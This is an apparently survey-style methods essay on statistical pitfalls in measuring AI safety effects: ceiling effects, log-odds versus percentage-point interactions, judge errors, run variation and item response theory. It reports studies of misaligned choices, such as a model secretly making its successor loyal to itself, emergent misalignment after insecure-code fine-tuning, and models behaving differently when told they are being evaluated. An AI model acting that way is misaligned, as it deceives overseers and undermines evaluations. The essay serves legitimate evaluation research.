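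Adjusting the standard errors is not a substitute, because it leaves the coefficient unchanged. *RefusalBench* (2026) analyses refusals of biological research prompts with a logistic regression that clusters its standard errors by prompt, which corrects the uncertainty for the similarity between answers to the same prompt. The paper justifies this simpler method by the small differences between prompts, whose log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.64. If those differences are roughly normal, pooling shrinks an effect by less than a tenth, so the method does little harm there, but it would be a bad choice for the benchmark in the table.

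### Precision near 100%

Even with a uniform set of prompts, the log-odds scale becomes very imprecise near its ends. With n prompts per model and independent errors, the variance of the estimated interaction is the sum over the four models of

1/(n·p(1 − p)),

which is the formula Ding and VanderWeele use in their test for odds ratios. As p approaches 100%, p(1 − p) approaches zero and the variance grows without limit. In percentage points, the corresponding term is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks.

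The table applies both formulas to the 50/88/88/98 example with 500 prompts per model, and then to easier prompts that raise every model's log-odds by 3.

| | Original prompts | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| One factor (A or B) | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Both | 98.2% | 99.91% |
| Expected failures with both | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction in log-odds | 0 ± 0.8 | 0 ± 3.3 |
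| Interaction in percentage points | −28.0 ± 6.1 | −3.5 ± 2.1 |

An interval of ±3.3 means that B could multiply or divide A's odds ratio by as much as 27. A researcher who found "no significant interaction in log-odds" on the easier prompts would have learned almost nothing, yet the same answers would give her a significant negative interaction in percentage points. Reporting only the log-odds result could make the factors look independent, while reporting only the percentage-point result could make them look redundant.

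The formula understates the uncertainty here because it assumes enough failures for the errors to be roughly normal. The model with both factors has a 63% chance of no failures in 500 prompts. To restore an interval of ±0.8, the researcher would need about 8,900 prompts per model, or about 35,700 answers in total. She could cut that total by about a third by giving more prompts to the models that rarely fail, since the model with both factors contributes 77% of the variance. Harder prompts would help far more. On the easier prompts, the four models together fail only about 31 times in 2,000 answers, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison can use only the prompts where at least one model failed.

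Reviews of medical trials find that effects vary between groups more often in percentage points than in odds ratios. Ding and VanderWeele caution that this may be partly because the tests differ in precision. They considered every possible combination of four observed rates, with 100 people per group. A test on the percentage-point scale would fail to detect an interaction in 21.4% of the combinations, compared with 25.3% for a test on the odds-ratio scale. This gap is small, but the calculation counts all combinations equally, and some combinations of refusal rates are more likely than others on safety benchmarks.

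### Cells at exactly 100%

If a model refuses every prompt, its estimated log-odds of refusal are infinite, and the interaction is infinite or undefined. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026), a small study, tested four open models on the same 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B both refused all 100 in English, but refused 60 and 7 respectively in Somali.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, fails when every answer is a refusal. Every resample of 100 refusals contains 100 refusals, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Dahir instead used the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates compatible with the result. For n refusals out of n, its lower end is n/(n + 3.84), or 96.3% for 100 prompts. In log-odds, that interval runs from 3.3 to infinity.

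It would be easy to conclude that language and choice of model interact, since the two models are equal in English and 53 points apart in Somali. In log-odds the Somali gap is 3.0. But if Llama's true rate in English were 98.9% (log-odds of 4.5) and Gemma's 99.94% (7.5), the gap would be 3.0 there too, and both would still have about a 31% chance of a perfect score. The English results can't rule out additive effects in log-odds. (Low refusal in Somali did not always mean harmful help either, because 81 of Llama's 100 answers were too garbled or off-topic to classify.)

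The penalised likelihood method that the statistician David Firth proposed in 1993 always gives a finite estimate. When four coefficients are fitted to four refusal rates, it amounts to adding half a refusal and half a failure to each model's count. This removes much of the bias in ordinary logistic regression when failures are few. At a perfect score, however, the estimate depends only on the number of prompts. The estimated log-odds are 5.3 after 100 refusals out of 100, 6.9 after 500 out of 500, and 9.2 after 5,000 out of 5,000. If two models have perfect scores on test sets of different sizes, their estimates will differ only because of the sizes. A researcher who uses this method should also give the Wilson interval and the raw counts.

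### Near-separation

Perfect scores are the simplest case of a wider problem called separation, in which a variable or combination of variables predicts the outcome without error for at least part of the data. The best-fitting coefficient is then infinite, but software may stop at a large number and print it as if it were an estimate. With many variables, separation is hard to see by eye. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) presents a package that checks for it. In data on 6,544 eligible Ohio voters, used to predict who turned out in 2004, the package detected separation affecting 757 people.

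Recent studies of refusals report extreme coefficients. For example, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports coefficients of −19.34 for two Qwen models compared with Llama2-13b. Taken literally, a coefficient of that size means that switching to Qwen divides the odds of a refusal by about 250 million. The paper treats this as a strong negative association, but a more likely explanation is that the Qwen models hardly ever refused. The regression penalized extreme coefficients, but evidently too weakly to prevent them.

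*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) varied the relationship and the behaviour described in its prompts. In the baseline cell, Claude's log-odds of refusal are −6.69, a refusal rate of about 0.1%. The odds ratio for one relationship compared with that baseline is 36.9, with an interval from 5.0 to 274.8. ChatGPT refused somewhat more often in the baseline, and its interval for the same comparison is narrower, from 2.7 to 10.3. The paper reports only main effects and tests the interactions together in a single overall test, which is sensible when the comparison depends on so few refusals.

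Liu and colleagues mention near-separation as one reason for reporting a linear probability model, which is an ordinary regression on refusals coded as 0 and 1. Its coefficients are in percentage points and stay finite. Simonsohn warns that this model hides the problem of curvature without fixing it. Liu and colleagues' results for four models developed in the United States illustrate his point. These models refused about 0.5% of requests that did not involve organising people, whether the requests supported or opposed the government. They refused requests to organise about 14 percentage points more often when the requests opposed the government. No increasing change of scale can remove this interaction, but that depends on the first two refusal rates being tied near zero, and each of those rates reflects roughly one refusal.

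### When the judge makes more errors than the model

All these calculations assume correct labels. Suppose a judge model wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful answers and makes no other mistakes. On the easier prompts above, the model with both factors truly fails 0.09% of the time, but its measured failure rate is 1.09%, so more than nine in ten of its recorded failures are the judge's errors. The four models' measured log-odds become 2.81, 4.08, 4.08 and 4.51, which gives a false interaction of −0.85. On the original prompts, where failures are common, the same judge produces a false interaction of −0.30.

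Using more prompts would make these wrong values more precise without correcting them. Missing real failures, the opposite mistake, is much less harmful near the ceiling. If the judge misses a tenth of all real failures, every failure rate falls by the same proportion and the interaction in log-odds barely changes.

Actual error rates are large by this standard. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers label 3,436 responses and settled the disagreements with machine assistance. This changed 133 labels, 116 of them to "refusal", and raised the overall refusal rate from 42.9% to 45.8%. Their main result, the gap between China and foreign countries, grew only from 58.7 to 62.2 points. A 3-point shift is tolerable when the refusal rate is near 45%, but it would exceed any difference between models that fail on fewer than 1% of prompts.

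Checking a judge to the necessary standard takes a lot of work. Dahir compared 74 of the judge's labels with his own and found no disagreement. He says this proves little, because the refusals were short and formulaic and the garbled answers were obvious. He also saw the judge's labels while checking. Even a blind check of 74 labels with no disagreement would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge mislabels fewer than 0.1% of refusals would require checking about 3,000 of them and finding no mistakes. Near the ceiling there are few recorded failures, so it takes less work to check them all by hand and correct the false ones.

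A judge can also fail to classify a response. Dahir's judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, declined to classify 34 of the 800 responses, apparently because of their content. He labelled them himself and found three harmful answers and 14 refusals. Dropping such cases could remove more responses from the models that give the most explicit harmful answers than from the others.

### Variation between training runs

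A confidence interval based on 500 prompts does not account for the variation between training runs described earlier. Suppose the log-odds of refusal vary across repeated runs of one recipe with a standard deviation of 0.3, an invented figure. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals for the 50/88/88/98 example, treating the 0.3 as known.

| | 500 prompts per run | 5,000 prompts per run |
|---|---|---|
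| One run per recipe | ±1.4 | ±1.2 |
| Four runs per recipe | ±0.7 | ±0.6 |

With one run per recipe, the interval would be at least ±1.18 however many prompts were used. In practice the researcher also has to estimate the variation between runs, and one run of each of the four recipes provides no information about it. Two runs per recipe allow a rough estimate, but the multiplier for the interval then rises from the usual 1.96 to 2.78.

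Medical statisticians call this design a cluster-randomised factorial trial. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes trials that tested two ways of improving the feedback British hospitals receive on blood transfusion. Each trial assigned about 130 hospital trusts to the four combinations and measured outcomes in patients. A trained model corresponds to a trust, and a prompt to a patient. An experiment with four models is therefore like a trial with one trust in each group, however many patients the trial includes.

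Estimating an interaction makes the shortage worse. The interaction p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 has twice the standard error of A's average effect, so a researcher needs four times as many runs to estimate it as precisely. The analysis of variance divides this interaction by two. Walwyn and colleagues recount that the statistician Frank Yates chose that divisor partly to give the interaction the same standard error as the average effect.

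Liu and colleagues show how much the choice of unit can matter. Among the four Chinese-developed models, a request to organise people raised refusals by almost 19 points more if the activity was political than if it was not. The p-value was 0.037 when they treated the topics as the source of uncertainty, but 0.26 when they treated the four models as the source. The result therefore supports a claim about these four models on similar topics, but is weak evidence for a claim about such models in general.

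They also tested whether the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. It was larger by 18.4 points, but leaving out two of the four American models changed this to −0.9. With eight models there are only 70 ways to assign four to each country, and about a quarter of them gave an interaction at least as large as the one observed. These models differ by far more than chance variation between training runs, so repeated runs of one recipe should vary less. A developer can find out how much less only by training the same recipe again.

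## Experiments that vary alignment training

Tice and colleagues studied whether documents about AI systems in the pretraining data change how a model later behaves, and whether the difference persists after post-training (supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training). They did not set out to measure interactions, but they trained models with enough combinations of measures to fill several two-by-two tables.

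### Four cells from one experiment

Each of 4,174 questions describes a scenario and has the model choose between an aligned action and a misaligned but tempting one. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The outcome is the failure rate, which is the share of misaligned choices averaged over eight versions of the prompt that differ in layout and option order. A model that chooses at random, or always takes the first option, fails 50% of the time.

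The team generated the synthetic "alignment documents" for the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect generalised. The rates below are for the first group unless stated otherwise.

Before post-training, models made misaligned choices 44.7% of the time without alignment documents and 9.2% with them. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 33.5% and 9.3%. The documents therefore lowered the rate by 35.5 percentage points before post-training and 24.2 points after it. Without that system prompt, the post-trained models' rates were 34.9% and 13.2%.

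The table gives the failure rates for these and other sets of four models, with the interaction recomputed on three scales. The sign of the log failure rate is reversed so that, in every column, a positive interaction means that B helps more, or does less harm, when A is present. The last two rows come from *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), which compared a base model with its post-trained version. The other rows come from Tice and colleagues.

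| A | B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Points | Log-odds | Log failure rate (reversed) | Order reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment documents throughout | Post-training | 44.7% | 9.2% | 34.9% | 13.2% | −13.8 | −0.82 | −0.61 | Yes |
| The same | Post-training, "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt | 44.7% | 9.2% | 33.5% | 9.3% | −11.3 | −0.48 | −0.30 | Near tie |
| Alignment documents at the end | Post-training | 44.7% | 0.9% | 34.9% | 15.2% | −24.1 | −3.39 | −3.07 | Yes |
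| Misalignment documents throughout | Post-training | 44.7% | 50.8% | 34.9% | 26.9% | +14.1 | +0.62 | +0.39 | Yes |
| Misalignment documents at the end | Post-training | 44.7% | 73.5% | 34.9% | 45.7% | +18.0 | +0.78 | +0.23 | No |
| Data filtering | Post-training | 44.7% | 30.9% | 34.9% | 30.8% | −9.7 | −0.41 | −0.24 | Near tie |
| Data filtering | Alignment documents, before post-training | 44.7% | 30.9% | 9.2% | 4.2% | −8.8 | +0.25 | +0.41 | No |
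| Data filtering | Alignment documents, after post-training with the same prompt as row 2 | 33.5% | 27.7% | 9.3% | 7.3% | −3.8 | −0.01 | +0.05 | No |
| Post-training | "Evaluation" instead of "live user" wording, harmful answers | 20.4% | 7.1% | 26.1% | 3.6% | +9.2 | +1.04 | +0.93 | Yes |
| Post-training | "Evaluation" instead of neutral wording, answers other than refusals | 74.3% | 52.5% | 74.3% | 40.7% | +11.8 | +0.48 | +0.25 | Tie |

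Tice and colleagues report these rates only as percentages. Burnat and Davidson report their interactions in log-odds and give the framing effects in percentage points as well.

### When post-training makes a model worse

In the first row, post-training lowers the failure rate by 9.8 points without alignment documents and raises it by 4.0 points with the documents. If that reversal is real, then by the two-by-two rule no change of scale can remove the interaction. But the standard errors across prompt versions are about 1.0 and 1.5 points for the two rates with documents, so the rise is only about 2.2 times its standard error. With the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt, the rise shrinks to 0.1 points.

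The evidence is stronger for models that saw the documents late. The team also added the documents only during midtraining, or only during a final billion tokens of extra pretraining, and repeated all three timings on filtered data. Without a system prompt, post-training raised the failure rate of all six models by 4 to 18 percentage points. The rate for the model in the third row rose from 0.9% to 15.2%, and from 0.6% to 12.6% on the held-out questions.

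Each of these models comes from a single training run. Tice and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the runs, and they cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across random seeds. Variation between runs could easily produce a 4-point rise in one model, but it is unlikely to explain a rise in all six, although several of them share a pretraining checkpoint and all had the same post-training data.

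A change in the test is harder to rule out. The base models received prompts that began by telling them they were an AI and ended with an opening bracket for the answer, while the post-trained models received chat prompts. The rule about order reversals assumes that one increasing curve connects a model's tendency to its score. The two sets of prompts could have different curves, in which case comparing base and post-trained models would mix the effect of training with the effect of the prompts.

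For example, suppose that post-trained models more often answer by position alone. The team presented every question in both orders, so such answers are misaligned half the time and raise a very low failure rate. The data limit how much of the rise this can explain. With the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt, the model in the third row fails 9.4% of the time, so at most 18.8% of its answers can be positional. Without the prompt, if that share is no higher, at least 7% of the model's other answers are misaligned, compared with 0.9% of all answers before post-training, so a reversal probably remains after allowing for positional answers.

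Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch in the data. Their alignment documents deal with deception and power-seeking, whereas the safety examples in post-training deal mostly with misuse, such as toxic content and requests for dangerous information. This explains why post-training might not help, but not why it would do harm. The model may have forgotten some of what it learned from the documents, but a further 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions left failure rates roughly unchanged.

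The best time to add the documents also depends on post-training. Before post-training, the unfiltered model with documents only in midtraining fails less often than the model with documents throughout (6.0% against 9.2%), but after post-training it fails more often (24.2% against 13.2%). The filtered models show the same reversal, from 2.3% against 4.2% to 20.4% against 15.6%. The change of prompts between stages cannot be responsible, because each comparison is between models at the same stage with the same prompts. A developer who chose between these schedules using base-model scores would have picked the one that fails more often after post-training. However, the models with documents throughout also saw eleven times as many synthetic tokens, so the schedules differ in quantity as well as timing. Tice and colleagues cite related work by Sam and co-workers on when to introduce safety measures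 during pretraining.

### Misalignment documents that seemed to help

The team also trained models on documents in which AI systems choose the misaligned action. Before post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout failed more often than the baseline (50.8% against 44.7%). After post-training, it failed less often (26.9% against 34.9%). Here too, each comparison is between models at the same stage, so the different prompts used before and after post-training cannot have caused the reversal.

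The misalignment documents clearly stopped looking harmful after post-training, but the evidence that they were harmful before it is weaker. Before post-training, the gap is 6.1 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, and it shrinks to 0.5 points on the held-out questions (40.1% against 39.6%). After post-training, the model with misalignment documents does better than the baseline on both sets of questions and with all four system prompts tested, by between 8 and 21 points.

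The standard errors only cover variation between prompt versions. If failure rates varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a gap of 8 points between two single runs would no longer be statistically significant. For a gap of 21 points to lose significance, the standard deviation would have to be more than 7 points. The two models also differ in more than the documents. The baseline is a checkpoint from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance*, and the models with documents throughout were trained on their data in a different order.

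Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, an idea they take from Li and co-workers. Consistent with this, models that saw misalignment documents only in midtraining or at the very end remained worse than the baseline after post-training, at 44.6% and 45.7%.

But the early-exposure model's failure rate had already dropped substantially before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misalignment documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their setup and have no clear explanation for the drop. Without a second run, it is hard to tell an effect of early exposure from a peculiarity of this one model.

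### When the scale changes the advice

For data filtering and alignment documents, the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. Before post-training, filtering lowers the failure rate by 13.8 percentage points without the documents and by 5.0 points with them, so on this scale the two measures partly replace each other. Tice and colleagues call the added benefit of filtering marginal and doubt that it justifies filtering a large dataset. Yet filtering removes 31% of failures without the documents and 54% with them, so the two measures seem to reinforce each other when the reduction is measured as a proportion of failures.

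The interaction is −8.8 percentage points (standard error about 2.6), +0.25 in log-odds (standard error 0.29), and +0.41 in log failure rates (standard error 0.27). These standard errors assume that the reported errors are independent. The data therefore support a negative interaction in percentage points but are compatible with no interaction on the other two scales.

"Marginal" is a fair description for a developer who counts misaligned decisions on questions like these, but it would be a poor one for someone who needs a very low failure rate and has already gotten the large improvement from the documents.

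After post-training, the interaction between these measures nearly disappears in log-odds. With the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt, it is −3.8 points, −0.01 in log-odds and +0.05 in log failure rates. Even the interaction in points is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Without a system prompt, when the documents are present, the failure rate is 15.6% with filtering and 13.2% without it, a difference well within the error.

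Filtering and post-training are closest to the two measures that many developers would combine. On the main questions, post-training lowers failures by 9.8 points in the unfiltered model but by only 0.1 points in the filtered one. On the held-out questions, it lowers them by 10.4 points in the unfiltered model and raises them by 2.9 points in the filtered one. A ceiling cannot explain the lack of improvement in the filtered model, which still fails on about 31% of the main questions. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model's training data contained so little about AI behaviour in high-stakes situations that the model learned little about the considerations involved. The safety examples in post-training would not have taught it these considerations.

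None of these results can establish that both measures are necessary, because each measure's success rate on its own is too high. A corresponding test can still detect redundancy. For documents added at the end, the failure rate with neither measure is 8.9 points higher than the sum of the failure rates with each measure alone, a difference of about three standard errors. So on some questions, either measure alone largely prevents the failure. For documents throughout, the difference is 0.6 points, which is very weak evidence of redundancy.

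Scale also matters outside pretraining research. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) estimates how much an effect on refusal varies between pairs of open-weight releases, and the estimated variation ranges from high to low depending on the outcome scale and the variance model.

### Telling the model that it is being tested

Burnat and Davidson varied only one training factor, comparing the base model Olmo-3-7B with the version that the Allen Institute for AI made from it through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Their second factor was the wording of the prompt. They presented the same request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or on its own as a neutral version.

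The evaluation used 20 requests, each in two paraphrases and three framings, and sampled seven answers to every version, for a total of 840 answers per model. A judge model that was not shown the framing sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers, off-topic answers and continuations of the prompt. The refusal and harmful-answer rates therefore do not add up to 100%, and an intervention that raises one need not lower the other.

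Mentioning an evaluation left the base model's refusal rate at 25.7%, the same as with neutral wording, but raised the post-trained model's from 47.5% to 59.3%. The interaction in log-odds is +0.48 (p = 0.050, or p = 0.062 when resampling the 20 requests to estimate uncertainty). This interaction is only borderline non-removable, because the base model's two rates are tied, and a change of outcome scale could remove the interaction if mentioning an evaluation had raised the base model's rate even slightly.

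The result also depends on how the analysis handles differences between requests, which range from instructions for making explosives to a plot summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. When Burnat and Davidson gave each request its own baseline, the estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.67. Pooling such different requests should shrink the estimate because of non-collapsibility.

The evaluation and live-user framings reverse order between the base and post-trained models. Compared with the live-user framing, the evaluation framing lowers the refusal rate by 10.7 points in the base model (p = 0.011) and raises it by 4.3 points in the post-trained model (p = 0.141). It raises the rate of harmful answers by 5.7 points in the base model (p = 0.055) and lowers it by 3.6 points in the post-trained model (p = 0.024). For each outcome, the difference is statistically significant in only one of the two models.

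There is also a floor effect, since the post-trained model gave no harmful answers under either framing for 14 of the 20 requests. A single request accounts for 29 of the model's 48 harmful answers across the three framings.

When a second judge model, Llama Guard, labels the responses, the interaction between post-training and the live-user comparison falls from about 1.04 in log-odds to 0.36 (p = 0.159), though it keeps its direction. Llama Guard flags any response that contains unsafe material, whereas the first judge assesses whether the response actually helps with the harmful task. About half of the post-trained model's responses to the more harmful requests were empty, and the first judge's instructions count an empty response as a refusal, so many of the model's refusals were not explicit.

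Burnat and Davidson call their study a pilot and plan a version with 480 requests. They also tested four post-trained models from other developers, and all four refused less often under the evaluation framing than under the live-user framing, as the Olmo base model did. So even if the interaction is real, it may be specific to how the Allen Institute trained Olmo.

### Clean scores on standard tests

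Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Alignment documents did not prevent it in experiments by Tice and colleagues, where all four main models became misaligned after such fine-tuning.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies for the misalignment caused by training on bad data. The first mixes benign examples into the bad data, and the second trains on benign examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested or acceptable. All three brought misaligned answers close to zero on standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but many came back when the prompt resembled the training data.

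The mixing experiment shows how a floor can hide the effect of training. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mixtures with different shares of insecure code. On the standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 2.1% of the time for every share up to 90%. When the team used a system prompt to request answers as Python strings, the rate was 31.2% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 43.3% for those trained on 90%. A researcher who used only the standard questions would see almost no effect of the share of insecure code, and so could hardly detect an interaction between that share and another training factor.

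Some remedies leave more misaligned behavior than others. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time on standard questions and only 0.41% with the Python prompt. Inoculated models could behave much worse. In one experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt used a particular format. Most inoculated models did so rarely or never without a system prompt, but nearly always when the prompt included the inoculation instruction.

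One of these experiments comes close to showing joint necessity, though for misaligned answers instead of safe ones. The team trained GPT-4.1 either on secure code or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, then asked the standard questions with and without a classroom framing. The misalignment rate averaged 7.1% for models trained on the insecure code and tested with the classroom framing, and was close to zero in the other three cells. Since 7.1% exceeds the sum of the two single-factor rates, some misaligned answers required both the insecure code and the classroom framing. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, with a rate of 0.3% in the same cell.

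A prompt with a cue differs from the standard question in more than difficulty. On a question about being granted one wish, GPT-4o's misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and became less common as the share grew further. To check this, the team trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. A single underlying tendency that always rises with the amount of bad data cannot produce this pattern, whatever curve connects it to the scores.

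Dubiński and colleagues also repeated their training, which Tice and colleagues could not afford to do. They inoculated ten copies of GPT-4.1 in the Hitler experiment and excluded one in which inoculation failed. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the other nine identified as Hitler in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers. Fine-tuning on a small, strange dataset may be far less stable than pretraining on 500 billion tokens. Still, this spread is a reason not to assume that two runs of the same recipe will score within a few points of each other on unusual prompts.

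The same floor may affect a finding by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They induced misalignment with bad examples of one task, such as giving advice or summarising, in one subject area, such as medicine. The misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects than to other tasks. When they then trained the misaligned models on good examples, the choice of task hardly mattered, because almost any set of good examples brought misalignment close to zero. The repair could be general, or the test could not show differences so close to its floor, as with the standard questions put to GPT-4.1. Adding cues from the original bad data to the test would help to separate these explanations.

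Askin and colleagues also separated the effects of the teacher and the data, which usually change together when one model learns from another. They kept a misaligned teacher model fixed and changed the data on which it supervised the student. They say the teacher determines where misalignment appears most strongly, while the data act as a gate that controls how much gets through. If the gate multiplies each teacher's effect by the same factor, the teacher and the data interact when misalignment is measured in percentage points but not when it is measured in log rates. The gate description therefore implies a particular scale, which a researcher could test by checking whether the ratio of effects between datasets is the same for each teacher.

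### Checking whether a ceiling explains an interaction

Researchers can check for a ceiling effect by leaving out the results closest to the maximum and seeing whether the interaction remains. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, using arithmetic problems in 15 languages. They compared existing models rather than training new ones. Large models were better at arithmetic, all models did better in languages with more text on the web, and the gap between languages was smaller for large models. A ceiling on the large models' English scores could also produce this smaller gap.

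Their logistic model gives an interaction of −0.27 in log-odds between model size and the amount of text available in a language. Because the problems require only school arithmetic, they worried about saturation. They refitted the logistic model at several performance thresholds and report that their findings remained stable.

The pattern of Enevoldsen and colleagues' estimates makes this check worthwhile. They report five interactions among model size, available text, step-by-step reasoning and a language's structural distance from English. Each has the opposite sign to the product of its two main effects, which is what a single flattening curve would produce, as in Tukey's test. The magnitudes of the interactions fit such a curve less well. A curve that fully explained the interaction of −0.27 would also produce one of about +0.09 between model size and distance from English, but the estimate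 is only +0.02. Even before the refitting, then, a simple bend in the scale does not fully explain the interactions.

An alignment researcher with four models cannot copy this check exactly, because dropping the highest-scoring model leaves only three. She could drop easy prompts instead. But if she uses the models' answers to decide which prompts are easy, chance partly determines which prompts she keeps, which can bias the estimate. It is safer to choose the prompts before seeing any results. Askin and colleagues had a judge model rate, from the prompt alone, how much room each prompt left for a coherent misaligned answer. A question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Prompts with higher ratings produced more misaligned answers after fine-tuning, so she could use such ratings to find prompts where a difference between training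 recipes has room to appear.

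## Studies across many models: how saturated safety benchmarks are

Many of the models in the previous section failed often enough for differences to show. Developers' published scores leave much less room for differences, as in the three-way tie at 100% on Anthropic's single child-safety requests. Comparisons across many developers' models show how common such ceilings are and whether a latent score can replace the percentage.

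### Which safety tests are near the ceiling

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that combines five benchmarks into one score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited its results for 81 models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They chose the four datasets that could plausibly measure "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating prompts. A response passed only if two judge models both gave it full marks. On three of the datasets, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. Only HarmBench, where the average was 67%, still separated the models well.

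*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports how many models scored above 95% on six safety benchmarks. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Benchmark | Average pass rate (Stewart and colleagues) | Models above 95% (Spagliardi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 92–94% | 67 of 77 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 92–94% | Some |
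| XSTest, harmful prompts | 92–94% | – |
| HarmBench | 67% | 19 of 77 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | – | 0 of 82 |
| SafetyBench | – | 0 of 29 |
| WMDP, biology questions | – | 0 of 29 |

Two of the three benchmarks without a ceiling, SafetyBench and WMDP, are multiple-choice tests and do not measure refusals. On WMDP, a model counts as unsafe if it knows the answer. AIR-Bench is the only test in the table that presents harmful requests and on which no model scored above 95%.

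With scores this high, many pairs of training factors cannot have additive effects in percentage points, because the model with both would have to pass more than 100% of the prompts. However, Stewart and colleagues point out that a test saturated for these 81 models can still work for weaker ones. A researcher who trains small models should therefore check the scores of her own four models before rejecting a benchmark.

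### What "29 of 60 benchmarks" means

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 language model benchmarks. Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the top five models are tied, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the uncertainty, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

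These counts depend heavily on the formula for the standard error. The usual formula divides by the number of test questions, n, but the study divides by the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. This makes the standard error much larger. On MATH-500, a mathematics test with 500 questions, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The study's formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92 (very high), while the usual formula gives 0.7 points and an index of 0.14 (low). For a test of this size, the study's "high" category can include gaps of up to 2.8 ordinary standard errors, and a gap that large would be statistically significant in a conventional test.

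Akhtar and colleagues compared the two formulas and found that they rank the benchmarks similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29. The formula also partly explains their finding that larger tests are less saturated, because the index includes n.

A high index does not always indicate a ceiling effect either. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although the top models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish such stagnation from saturation, which also requires top scores near the benchmark's apparent maximum. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn against treating any fixed score as the point of saturation. They also cite a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical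 tests to compare results.

The study also provides little evidence about safety benchmarks. Only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024, has "safety benchmark" in its title. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is related to safety and has a moderate index of 0.55. Most of the others test knowledge, reasoning, coding or language skills. The HELM Safety audit is better evidence that refusal scores bunch near 100%.

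### How item response theory spreads models out

Item response theory replaces the percentage with an estimate of a latent trait. In its most common form, the two-parameter logistic model, the chance that a language model answers a prompt safely is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

This is the logistic function of a(θ − b), where θ is the language model's latent safety. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model answers safely half the time, and its discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of a safe answer rises with θ around that point. If every prompt has a = 1 and b = 0, models with θ of 0, 2 and 4 answer safely 50%, 88.1% and 98.2% of the time, as in the opening worked example. Here θ is the log-odds of a safe answer.

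θ has an advantage over percentage scores when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose two models refuse 50 and 80 of 100 difficult prompts. If the benchmark also contains 900 prompts that every model refuses, their scores become 95% and 98%. The extra prompts shrink the gap in percentages from 30 points to 3 but do not change the estimated gap in θ.

A prompt that every model refuses is compatible with any sufficiently low difficulty, so it cannot help to rank them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items in eight benchmarks. They removed items on which the models did not differ, along with unanswered ones, which left 5,067. The amount that any other prompt contributes to the estimate of θ is its information,

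a²P(1 − P).

A prompt provides the most information when the chance of a safe answer is 50%. With a = 1, 250 prompts that a model refuses 99.9% of the time provide as much information as one prompt that it refuses half the time.

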